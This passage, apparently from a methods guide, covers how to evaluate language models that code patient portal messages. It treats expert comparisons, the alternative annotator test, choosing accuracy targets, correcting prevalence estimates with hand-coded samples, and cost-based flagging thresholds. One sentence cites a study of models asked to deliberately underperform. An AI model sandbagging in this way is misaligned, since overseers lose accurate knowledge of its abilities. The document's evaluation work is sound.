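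*What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns about the same problem with averaged ratings. Two experts rated emotional support on several factors, and their kappa for the "endorse" factor was only 0.40. Two language models had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average on that factor. Averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation, so the higher figures don't mean the models outperformed the experts.

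The opposite choice, accepting a match with any expert, can overstate a model's performance even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Xu and colleagues' study of autism forums may have the same weakness. They report that their best model matched the human reference labels 79.18% of the time, averaged over their annotation tasks, while the two coders matched each other 81.65% of the time. If the reference labels were the coders' agreed labels, a single independent coder would probably match them more than 81.65% of the time, so the model would be more than 2.47 percentage points behind. The EPPC-CARE study avoids this problem by scoring both the expert and the model against the same reference.

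### The alternative annotator test

A team with several experts can avoid treating any one set of labels as the truth. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose leaving out one annotator at a time and checking whether the model's labels or that annotator's are closer to those of the other annotators. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

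For each annotator $j$, the test calculates two shares. $\rho_j^f$ is the share of items on which the model is at least as close to the remaining annotators as annotator $j$ is, and $\rho_j^h$ is the share on which annotator $j$ is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats annotator $j$ if the data show, by a paired t-test, that

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

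The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for testing several of them.

The EPPC-CARE tally can illustrate the calculation, using the reference in place of the remaining annotators. The model did at least as well as the expert in 44 + 20 = 64 of the 100 messages, a share of 0.64. The expert did at least as well as the model in 36 + 20 = 56, a share of 0.56.

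| Allowance $\varepsilon$ | One-sided p-value | Does the model beat the expert? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.19 | Not shown |

The model can replace this expert if a small loss is acceptable, but the data don't show that it is better than the expert. To test whether a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues set the allowance for loss to zero. The calculation also has the study's weaknesses, including the model's training on the reference's conventions.

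The choice of allowance can decide whether a model passes. Across the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues examined, nearly every model passed when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. An allowance of 0.2 is generous because, with enough messages, a model could pass even if the expert did better in 55% of them and the model in only 40%. A team should therefore choose the allowance before seeing any results and explain why a shortfall of that size is tolerable.

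Rare labels can also make the test too easy to pass. If 98% of messages contain no money problem, a model that never assigns "economic stability" ties with a careful expert on almost all of them and easily passes. Calderon and colleagues saw this with ratings of how consistent summaries were with their sources. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and a weak model passed by doing much the same. Their remedy is to give more weight to items with rare labels. Testing important labels separately also makes sense. In their results for images of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

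The original test requires the same annotators to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that needs only three or more human annotations per item, from any annotators. This version repeatedly draws three annotations per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 model–dataset pairings, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. On an image dataset with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine model–prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test can detect poor annotators when most people are right. It can't detect errors that the people and the model share, which Omar and colleagues describe as a limitation of every test based on human annotations.

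The Yale group may already have enough data for either version. If it kept both coders' original annotations, each of the 100 messages has three independent human annotations, including the expert's. The researchers could use triplet F1 to measure how closely any two annotations of a message match. A pass would still be weak evidence about outside experts, because all three people worked with the same team.

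### Errors in other clinical references

*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* compared five models with people on 300 German radiology reports. Under a margin set in advance, a model counted as no worse than people only if the data ruled out a loss of more than five percentage points. To create the reference, two people extracted the information from each report and a senior oncologist resolved their differences. If the study measured human accuracy from those same extractions, the people had an advantage, because any mistake both people made in the same way became part of the reference.

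Someone has to recheck such references to find out how often they are wrong. *Beyond human gold standards* describes 1,020 abstracts of clinical trials that two reviewers and an adjudicator had classified by whether the trial tested a drug. At least four language models disagreed with the human answer in 88 cases, and a review found the models correct in 38 of them (43%). By this measure the human reference was 96.3% accurate. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers reviewed only those 88 cases and would have missed any mistake the models shared with the reviewers. Most of the 88 were abstracts on which the two reviewers had originally disagreed.

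Data from routine records may contain more errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model's answers matched 83.8% of the routine values in a radiation oncology test set. Manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine values were inaccurate. That is nearly half of the 16.2% that did not match, so errors in the reference probably caused a large part of the model's apparent error rate.

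These tasks are more factual than EPPC coding, where reviewers may often find both answers defensible. Nobody has published such a review of the EPPC reference, so we don't know how many of the model's and the expert's apparent errors are real.

### Design a stronger expert comparison

A better study would use at least three experts from outside the team that made the reference standard. Each would independently code the same set of at least 100 messages. The report should give every expert's score, because an average of 63% could come from three scores near 63% or from scores of 50%, 63% and 76%.

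A team can limit the expense of expert coding by having every expert code a shared set of messages and dividing the rest among them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians all rated a core of 200 items. Nine of them divided the other 3,600, with two physicians rating each item, and the tenth rated the items on which those two disagreed. The physicians did not discuss their ratings. The shared items show how much the physicians differ, and the rest provide more examples of uncommon cases.

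Outside experts will not know the team's unwritten conventions. To measure the effect, the team could score them twice on different messages, first with only the codebook and then after studying some annotated training messages. If their average score rises from 55% to 68%, much of the model's advantage over them in the first round probably came from having learned the conventions. The team could then write those conventions into the codebook.

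Each expert should also recode some messages several weeks later, to separate their own slips from real differences between experts. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that language-processing researchers rarely report such repeat coding. In the Twitter sentiment study, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other in all but one dataset.

| Expert's agreement with own earlier coding | Expert's agreement with the reference | Likely explanation |
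|---|---|---|
| High | High | The codebook leads different people to the same labels |
| High | Low | The expert consistently follows different conventions |
| Low | Low | The messages are ambiguous, the codebook is unclear or the expert is careless |

An expert's agreement with their own earlier coding is not an upper limit on the model's performance either. Richie and colleagues point out that their first simulation applies equally to one annotator who labels the same items twice.

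Finally, new adjudicators should review each difference from the reference without knowing where either annotation came from. They would see the message and both annotations, in random order and the same format, and decide whether one, both or neither is acceptable under the codebook. They should review the experts' differences as well as the model's, because otherwise only the model's score could rise.

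Here is an invented example for one expert and a model that each produce 650 triplets:

| | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Triplets that match the reference | 410 (63%) | 430 (66%) |
| Other triplets that the adjudicators accept | 100 | 60 |
| All acceptable triplets | 510 (78%) | 490 (75%) |

The model leads by three points before the review but trails by three afterwards, because the adjudicators judged more of the expert's departures from the reference to be reasonable. These percentages measure only precision, so the adjudicators would also need to check the reference triplets that each coder left out.

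This review, like an audit of the reference standard, should mix a random sample of undisputed annotations in with the disputed ones to catch errors that the model, the experts and the reference all share.

Fodeh and colleagues suggest using EPPC-CARE to produce first drafts that experts correct. Testing this would require comparing experts who work alone with experts who correct the model's drafts. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* describes a small comparison of this kind, in which four clinicians each extracted data for ten patients by hand and for ten others by correcting a model's output. The researchers recorded the time taken and scored both sets against one reference. In a similar study of portal messages, the people who make the reference must not see the model's drafts, or they may accept the same mistakes as the experts who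 correct them.

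## Check where an accuracy target comes from

Before testing a coding system, a team should state an accuracy target, the score it will accept as good enough. The team should ideally base the target on how it plans to use the codes, but many targets come from habit, an earlier paper or a grant application. The meaning of reaching a target depends on why the team chose it.

### Round numbers and promised figures

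A round accuracy target such as 80% is easy to remember, and a team that sets it before testing can't call whatever score it gets a success. But the choice of a round number gives no reason to think that 80% is enough for the task or that 79% is too low.

A model can also meet a round-number target for its overall score while many of its labels score below that number. The fine-tuned 70B model in the PVminerLLM study has a sub-code F1 of 81%, so it would meet a target of 80%. In the journal version, Fodeh and colleagues also report a score for each sub-code, and 15 of the 25 are below 80%. The most common sub-code, clinical care, makes up 18% of the annotations in the test set and scores 78%.

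An accuracy target set in a protocol, the plan that researchers write before a study, is more credible because they can't quietly lower it later, but it may still be a guess. Researchers can also easily evade the target if the protocol doesn't define accuracy. A team that had promised "80% for sub-codes" could report EPPC-CARE's 81%, scored once per message, and leave out the 67% it gets when the spans must match too. A useful protocol explains why the target was chosen and specifies the metric, the span rule and the test messages. If pilot coding later shows that the target was unreasonable, the team can change it openly and still report the result against the original.

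### Verbal bands for kappa

Many researchers judge kappa by a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example in their paper.

The scale has since become something of a standard, and Xu and colleagues, in their study of autism forums, call it "commonly accepted". Their two coders had an average kappa of 0.767, and their best model had a kappa of 0.736 against the human labels. Both values fall in the scale's "substantial" band, so the bands can't show whether the model is as good as the coders.

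McHugh argued in 2012 that the usual bands for interpreting kappa are too lenient for health research, and called values from 0.60 to 0.79 moderate. The EPPC coders' average kappa of 0.74 is therefore substantial on the usual scale but moderate on McHugh's.

A word like "substantial" doesn't show a clinic how many patients the coders would miss. Suppose two coders each find a money problem in 60 of 1,000 messages, but they agree on only 40. Kappa is 0.65, which Landis and Koch would call substantial, yet each coder has missed a third of the messages the other found. That may be fine for roughly estimating how common money problems are, but unacceptable for deciding whom to call.

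It is also a mistake to turn a kappa of 0.80 into an F1 target of 80%. If two coders each assign "salutation" to half of all messages, and 80% of the messages each coder picks are also picked by the other, F1 is 80% but kappa is only 0.60. Verbal bands are a reasonable shorthand for agreement between coders if the figure is given alongside, but they can't be used to set a pass mark for a model.

### An earlier model's score

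Beating an earlier model on the same messages and by the same rules shows progress. How much progress depends on which model the team chose to beat. In the EPPC-CARE study, Fodeh and colleagues list several earlier results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Triplet F1 |
|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 3.03% |
| Prompt with examples | 16.29% |
| Five further-training methods | 59.69% to 60.85% |
| EPPC-CARE | 63.10% |

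A new system that scored 30% would have nearly double the better prompt's score and still get most triplets wrong. Beating the best of the five trained methods, as EPPC-CARE did by 2.25 points, is a much harder test, but it doesn't establish that 63% is enough for any particular study.

An earlier model's score is a sound target when that model does the job well. If a hospital has shown that its current system is accurate enough for a monthly report, it can reasonably require a cheaper replacement to score about as high. The hospital should check that the evidence for the first system's accuracy exists, because the new target depends on it.

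### Targets written into a prompt

The version of the PVminerLLM study that Fodeh and colleagues released in March 2026 includes the longer prompt in an appendix. The prompt sets accuracy targets of above 95% each for codes and sub-codes, and above 98% for "character-perfect" spans. It also gives the model the role of an expert analyst with more than 95% accuracy.

The appendix gives no reason for these figures. The journal version describes the targets as "behavioral priors" that push the model towards cautious, defensible decisions, but doesn't explain why they are 95% and 98%. In the TAB-PO study, Fodeh and colleagues explain the purpose of each part of a similar prompt. They say the target has its own tagged block because tags keep a long instruction organized, but they don't discuss the numbers either.

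Telling a model to reach a score doesn't show that it did. With this prompt and no examples, the 70B model scored only 63% for codes. The model can't see the reference standard while it works, so it can't measure its own accuracy. It also can't aim for 95% on a single message with six labels, because five right is 83% and six right is 100%.

The span target is also unclear. If "character-perfect" means the model must copy each span exactly from the message, the 70B model met the target when the prompt included two examples, since about 98.1% of its spans were exact copies. If it means the model must mark the same words as the coders, the study has no comparable score, because its span rule accepts partial overlap. Even by that looser rule, the same model's span F1 was 69%.

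The published comparison doesn't show whether the stated targets helped, because the longer prompt also adds new coding rules, a four-step procedure and a final check. The short prompt also asks for labels from "the current sentence" in one place and from the message in another, which could by itself lead a model to leave labels out. Fodeh and colleagues write that the comparison isolates the effect of their prompt engineering, which is fair for the changes taken together but not for any one of them.

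The TAB-PO study compares the two kinds of prompt on six models. On the PVminer messages, the longer prompt improved 17 of 18 scores and raised code F1 by an average of 13.9 points. More than half of that average gain comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which scored zero with the short prompt, probably because of a formatting failure. Without that model, the average gain is 7.2 points, which could still come from any of the other changes.

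Clearer instructions alone can have a large effect. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests how models respond when a user's preferences leave the right action unclear. Spelling out the required content in the instructions raised GPT-6 Astra's share of accepted responses from 51% to 94%. The model's responses were all machine-readable before the change, so better formatting can't explain the rise.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of asking for a high score. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked models to answer at a set fraction of their usual accuracy, and the models did not reliably reach the requested level. This is only indirect evidence, because all of the requests were for lower scores. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a motivating statement, which encouraged the models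 but set no numerical target, improved performance but left it far below what the models' abilities would allow.

A team could run the missing experiment with little effort by keeping the longer prompt fixed and changing only the stated target. It would compare versions that ask for 80%, 95% and 99% with one that has no target. The role description would also have to change, because it repeats the 95% figure. If the scores barely differed, the team could drop the targets.

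The team should try each version in several wordings. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy could differ widely in how often a rewording changed the model's answers. The team should also run each prompt more than once. The 70B model's code F1 had a standard deviation of 0.66 points over three runs of the same prompt, so a one-point gain from a single run would mean little.

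The report of such a test should include precision and recall, because a model that becomes more cautious should assign fewer doubtful labels, which would tend to raise precision and lower recall. Fodeh and colleagues compare the short and long prompts only by F1, so their results don't show whether the long prompt had this effect. Extra caution might even be unhelpful here, because the prompted models' main weakness was missing labels.

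### Three separate targets and complete annotations

A team that needs complete triplets may set one target for codes, one for sub-codes and one for spans. Suppose a system labels 100 items and gets 90% of the codes, 85% of the sub-codes and 80% of the spans right. It has made 10 code errors, 15 sub-code errors and 20 span errors. The number of fully correct items depends on how often those errors fall on the same item:

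| How the errors fall | Fully correct items |
|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 100 − 10 − 15 − 20 = 55% |
| Independently | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 61% |
| On the same items as far as possible | 80% |

Two systems could therefore meet the same three targets while one produces 25 more usable annotations per hundred than the other. If a wrong code always makes the sub-code wrong, the 10 code errors are among the 15 sub-code errors, and the range narrows to 65–80%.

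EPPC-CARE tends to get the code and sub-code right or wrong together. With Qwen2.5-32B, its F1 is 86% for spans, 71% for spans with the right code and 67% for spans with the right sub-code. Given these figures, triplet F1, which requires the span, code and sub-code all to be right, could be anywhere from 51% to 67% if the scorer pairs the same spans each time. It would be 55% if code and sub-code errors were independent within the matched spans. The actual figure is 64%, near the top of the range.

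A prompted model can do far worse on complete triplets than its separate scores for codes, sub-codes and spans suggest. On the EPPC messages, Llama-3.1-8B prompted with a few examples would have passed targets of 55% for codes, 40% for sub-codes and 75% for spans, yet its triplet F1 was 16%.

Separate targets can guarantee joint quality only if they are very strict. To guarantee that 80% of items are fully correct, the three error rates must add up to no more than 20%, which means an average accuracy of at least 93.3% across the three parts. The targets in the PVminer prompt would guarantee at least 88% if they were accuracies on the same items, but the PVminerLLM study reports no joint score. It is simpler to set a target for complete triplets and use the separate scores to find which parts caused the errors when the system misses it.

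### The human expert as the standard

Now suppose a hospital requires an F1 of 90% for codes and 80% for sub-codes, and applies the requirement to the expert in the EPPC-CARE study:

| | Hypothetical target | Expert | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 90% | 87.25% | 2.75 |
| Sub-codes | 80% | 74.13% | 5.87 |

The expert and EPPC-CARE each miss both targets on the same messages. A hospital that rejected the model for missing them and went back to coding by hand might get annotations that match the reference no better.

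A hospital could instead require only that the model match the expert. This standard is sensible when the realistic choice is between the model and one person working alone, but the hospital still has to decide how large a gap it would tolerate. For codes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.83 points in the expert's favour to 1.94 in the model's. This would satisfy a hospital that tolerates a loss of five points but not one that tolerates three. Fodeh and colleagues warn against reading their comparison as proof that the model can replace expert annotation.

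A target of expert parity is also easier to reach with a worse codebook. If the definitions are vague, experts match the reference less often, so the model has a lower score to equal. A team could then meet the target by leaving the codebook unclear.

A target above the expert's score can therefore make sense if the team can improve the codebook. If clearer rules settled about 23% of the mismatches and the total number of labels stayed the same, the expert's sub-code F1 would rise from 74% to 80%. For codes, settling about 22% would raise it to 90%. A written rule for one repeated dispute, such as how to code a closing "Thank you", might settle many of these mismatches, but the team would then have to recode the reference and test the expert again.

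The intended use may also require higher accuracy than one expert can achieve. If a clinic plans to contact every patient who can't afford to come back, it can't accept a high rate of missed messages just because a trained coder would miss as many. It could have two people read each message, or use the model and a person together. If no arrangement reaches the target, the clinic should find another way to identify these patients, such as asking them directly.

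## Derive the accuracy needed from the use of the codes

Missed labels and wrong labels cause different problems depending on how a team uses the codes. The team can therefore work out the accuracy it needs by tracing how each kind of error affects the final result, which may be a percentage in a report, a difference between groups, a phone call to a patient or a corrected dataset.

### Counting how common a behaviour is

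Suppose a hospital wants to know how many messages mention social determinants of health, such as money or housing problems. It runs a model and counts the messages that receive the label. The predicted count is $TP + FP$, which equals $TP/\text{precision}$. The true count is $TP + FN$, which equals $TP/\text{recall}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{predicted count}}{\text{true count}} = \frac{TP/\text{precision}}{TP/\text{recall}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

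In the PVminerLLM study, Fodeh and colleagues give the precision and recall of the 70B model for every code, counting each code at most once per message. The counts follow directly:

| Code | Two-shot precision and recall | Predicted ÷ true | Fine-tuned precision and recall | Predicted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | 80.21%, 45.36% | 57% | 91.71%, 87.70% | 96% |
| Shared decision-making, patient | 40.91%, 53.33% | 130% | 79.20%, 76.19% | 96% |
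| Care coordination, provider | 56.88%, 71.43% | 126% | 83.20%, 80.00% | 96% |
| Care coordination, patient | 49.72%, 37.61% | 76% | 81.81%, 69.23% | 85% |
| Shared decision-making, provider | 40.13%, 32.05% | 80% | 51.35%, 38.46% | 75% |

With the two-shot prompt, the hospital would report little more than half of the messages about social determinants but 30% too many messages in which patients take part in decisions, so the prompted model's counts are too low for some codes and too high for others. A hospital that can tolerate a 10% error needs recall to be between 0.9 and 1.1 times precision. The fine-tuned model meets that requirement for the first three codes in the table but not for the last two.

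F1 is a poor guide to how accurate a count will be. For the provider's side of shared decision-making, fine-tuning raised F1 from 36% to 44% but made the count slightly worse. A model with 50% precision and 50% recall would get the count exactly right, because it would add as many false labels as it missed true ones. Similarly, EPPC-CARE with Qwen2.5-32B produces only about 3% too many triplets in total, although more than a third of its triplets don't match the reference.

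Errors that cancel in one set of messages may not cancel in another. In 1,000 messages, 100 of which mention a social determinant, the two-shot model finds 45 of the 100 and wrongly flags 11 of the other 900, so it reports about 57. If only 20 of a clinic's 1,000 messages mentioned one, a model with the same error rates would find 9 and wrongly flag 12, so it would report 21, which is slightly too many. Precision falls because there are fewer true cases to find. Anyone applying the 57% ratio of reported to actual cases to new messages should first check that such cases are about as common there as in the test set.

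### Comparing groups and relating codes to outcomes

A model that undercounts two groups by the same proportion can still show which one mentions money problems more often. The comparison fails when recall differs between the groups. Suppose each group sends 1,000 messages, of which 100 mention a money problem. One group tends to write "I can't afford it", and the model finds 90% of its 100 messages. The other tends to write "I'll have to see about next month", and the model finds 60%. In both groups, the model wrongly flags 2% of the remaining 900 messages.

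| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Share the model reports | 10.8% | 7.8% |

The 3-point difference comes entirely from the model, and coding more messages would only make it look more certain. An overall recall of 75% wouldn't reveal the problem. When the false-alarm rates are equal, the false difference is the true share multiplied by the gap in recall, here 10% × 30 points. So to keep the false difference below half a point for a behaviour found in 10% of messages, recall in the two groups must differ by less than 5 points.

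Equal error rates also distort a comparison, because they shrink real differences. The amount of shrinkage depends on whether the code is the outcome or the predictor in the analysis. If a researcher asks whether uninsured patients mention money more often, the code is the outcome, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (recall + specificity − 1). Specificity is the share of messages without the behaviour that the model correctly leaves unlabelled. If a researcher asks whether patients who mention money miss more appointments, the code is the predictor, and the multiplier is (precision + negative predictive value − 1). Negative predictive value is the share of unlabelled messages that lack the behaviour.

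For a behaviour found in 10% of messages, the PVminer figures for social determinants would preserve these shares of a true difference:

| Role of the code | Two-shot prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 44% | 87% |
| Predictor | 74% | 90% |

Low recall therefore does most harm when a rare code is the outcome, and low precision does most harm when it is the predictor. Heisey-Grove and colleagues used codes as predictors when they related message content to later blood sugar, so false positives would have been the bigger worry. Their analysis used shares of each patient's messages, so the multipliers would not apply exactly. This reasoning assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the other variable. If sicker patients write longer messages and the model misses more in long messages, the bias can go in either direction.

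Even highly accurate labels can make statistical results unreliable. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression whose outcome came from automated labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Correct the estimate with a hand-coded sample

A team can correct for the model's errors without coding every message by hand. People code a random sample, and the team measures the model's errors on that sample and adjusts the result for all messages. The required accuracy then depends partly on how many messages the team can code by hand.

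Here is an invented case. A hospital has 20,500 messages, and its coders label a random 500 for money problems:

| | Money problem | No money problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the message | 30 | 9 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 441 |

Recall is 30/50, or 60%, and specificity is 441/450, or 98%. Among the other 20,000 messages, the model flags 1,500, or 7.5%.

**Rogan–Gladen.** This estimator comes from a 1978 paper on screening tests. Let $\theta$ be the true share of messages with the behaviour, $p$ the share the model flags, $r$ its recall and $s$ its specificity. The flagged messages consist of true cases the model found and other messages it wrongly flagged, so $p = r\theta + (1-s)(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

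$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + s - 1}{r + s - 1} = \frac{0.075 + 0.98 - 1}{0.60 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.055}{0.58} \approx 9.5\%$$

The formula works only if recall and specificity are the same in the hand-coded messages as in the messages the team wants to count. The behaviour can be more common in one set than in the other, so the hand-coded messages can come from another study. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the estimate becomes unreliable when the denominator is near zero, which happens when the model flags messages with and without the behaviour at nearly the same rate. The formula can also give an impossible estimate, such as the negative one it would have given in this example if the model had flagged only 1% of messages.

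The correction can make an estimate much less precise. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. In a validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly given a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with almost no infections or with several times as many as the estimate. About 80% of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. A coronavirus antibody study in Santa Clara had the same problem with 371 known negatives. When *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) recalculated the study's results with that number, all but one of the confidence intervals included zero. The study team went on to gather 3,324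 known negatives. For a rare sub-code, a team likewise needs many hand-coded messages without the behaviour, because even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce most of the model's flags.

**Prediction-powered inference.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, skip recall and specificity and correct the average directly. In the hand-coded sample the model flagged 7.8% of messages and the true share was 10%, so the model was 2.2 points too low. Adding this to its figure for the other messages gives

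$$\hat\theta = 7.5\% - (7.8\% - 10.0\%) = 9.7\%$$

The hand-coded messages must be a random sample of the same pool, and the model must not have trained on them. In return, the method needs no assumption about what kinds of errors the model makes. The approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{N}}$$

where $n$ is the number of hand-coded messages, $N$ is the number of others, $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the model's label minus the human label, and $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance of the model's labels. *PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning parameter that gives the model less weight when its labels are poor.

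These are the results for the invented hospital:

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 7.5% | ±0.4 points, ignoring coding errors |
| 500 hand-coded messages alone | 10.0% | ±2.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.5% | ±3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.7% | ±2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 9.8% | ±2.0 points |

The model's own figure has by far the smallest margin, but it is the only one that is clearly biased. Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the model, because it uses the sample only to estimate error rates and discards what the sample shows about how common the behaviour is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful when the hand-coded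 messages are not a random sample of the pool. Its margin is also the least trustworthy in the table, since *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly. Edwards and colleagues suggest resampling both sets of messages instead.

The interval formula also sets an accuracy requirement. For a rare behaviour, the variance of the human labels is roughly the share of true cases, $TP + FN$, and the variance of the model's errors is roughly the share of mistakes, $FP + FN$. The untuned method therefore improves on hand coding alone only if $FP$ is smaller than $TP$, so the model's precision must be above about 50%. The two-shot prompt would fail this requirement for patients' shared decision-making, where its precision is 41%.

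Above that level, a more accurate model reduces the hand coding needed. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of messages, coders working without a model would need to label about 1,800 messages to estimate its frequency to within one percentage point. They would need to label about 1,250 with the two-shot prompt's precision and recall for social determinants, and about 390 with the fine-tuned model's. A team can compare those savings with the cost of fine-tuning.

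**Design-based supervised learning.** This method, which Egami and colleagues introduced, gives each message a corrected label and uses those labels in an ordinary regression. A second model, $\hat g$, first predicts the human label from the language model's label and other known facts about the message. The corrected label is

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded message $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is the probability with which the team chose to code it, and $Y_i$ is the human label. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the team codes one message in ten, and the coder finds a money problem. The corrected label is 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2. That is an odd value for one message, but the extra amount also makes up for similar messages that nobody checked. A message outside the sample keeps its 0.2.

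The method requires the team to know every $\pi_i$ and to give every message some chance of selection. The chances can differ, so a team studying money problems could sample flagged messages at a higher rate than the rest. The team could not code only flagged messages, because the sample would then contain no information about what the model misses.

Egami and colleagues tested the method by estimating how common each category was in existing collections of text, with 100 hand-coded examples per collection. In a collection on misinformation, a language model's labels were 78% accurate. The estimate from these labels alone was off by 9 points, and its 95% interval contained the true share less than 1% of the time. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its interval contained the true share 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand-coded examples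 alone. In a collection on toxicity, where the labels were only 57% accurate, the correction reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points. The correction is still valid when the labels are poor, but it improves little on using the hand-coded examples alone.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared this design-based method with prediction-powered inference in regressions on four datasets. On average, both methods came closer to the result from coding everything than hand-coded labels alone did, and the design-based method usually came closest. But on one dataset it did worse than hand-coded labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

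The original design-based method is for codes used as outcomes. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a version for codes used as predictors, which a study of messages and later blood sugar would need.

Two mistakes can invalidate any of these corrections. One is to use a single error rate for groups whose error rates differ. In the earlier comparison, a Rogan–Gladen correction with the average recall of 75% would change the reported shares of 10.8% and 7.8% to 12.1% and 7.9%, which makes the false difference larger. Correcting each group with its own recall gives 10% for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case when language models graded the exam answers of two other models. With a shared correction, the better model appeared worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value.

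The other mistake is to assume that the hand-coded labels are right. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated two coders who tended to err on the same difficult items. Correcting a model's labels with the coders' majority label gave an almost exactly right estimate of how common the behaviour was, because the coders' errors cancelled. A regression coefficient estimated from the same labels was too small by at least two-fifths of its true size, and its 95% interval never contained the true value. An accurate estimate of how common a behaviour is is therefore weak evidence that an estimated association is accurate.

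Their remedy is to have an adjudicator review a random part of the hand-coded sample, including some items on which the coders agree. This removed the bias, but in a test on Wikipedia comments, adjudicating a quarter of the sample gave an interval more than twice as wide as the one from correct labels for the whole sample.

### Flagging messages for action

Statistical correction cannot help a patient whose message the model missed. If a clinic wants to call everyone who mentions trouble paying for care, each missed message can leave a patient without a call, and each false alert takes up some staff time.

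In the PVminerLLM study, the two-shot prompt had a precision of 84% and a recall of 18% for economic stability, and the fine-tuned model had 88% and 79%. Compare them with an invented third system that flags anything remotely related to money. For every 100 messages with a money problem, and with invented costs of $5 for a false alert and either $100 or $20 for a missed message, the totals are:

| System | Missed | False alerts | F1 | Cost if a miss costs $100 | Cost if a miss costs $20 |
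|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-shot prompt | 82 | 3 | 30% | $8,215 | $1,655 |
| Fine-tuned model | 21 | 11 | 83% | $2,155 | $475 |
| Broad system | 5 | 145 | 56% | $1,225 | $825 |

If a miss costs $100, the clinic should choose the broad system, although its F1 is 27 points lower than the fine-tuned model's. The broad system finds 16 more patients and raises 134 more false alerts, about 8.4 for each extra patient. It is the better choice whenever a miss costs more than about $42, which is 8.4 times the cost of a false alert.

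The same reasoning applies to single messages. If a model gives a probability $q$ that a message mentions a money problem, the clinic should flag the message when the expected cost of ignoring it exceeds the expected cost of a false alert:

$$q \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-q) \times C_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a money problem costs $100 and a false flag costs $5, the clinic should flag any message with a probability above about 5%. If a miss costs $20, the cut-off is 20%. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 5% of the messages given a probability of 5% mention a money problem. The Yale systems write triplets without probabilities, so a clinic would have to estimate them another way, perhaps from how often repeated runs assign the label, and check the estimates against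 hand-coded messages.

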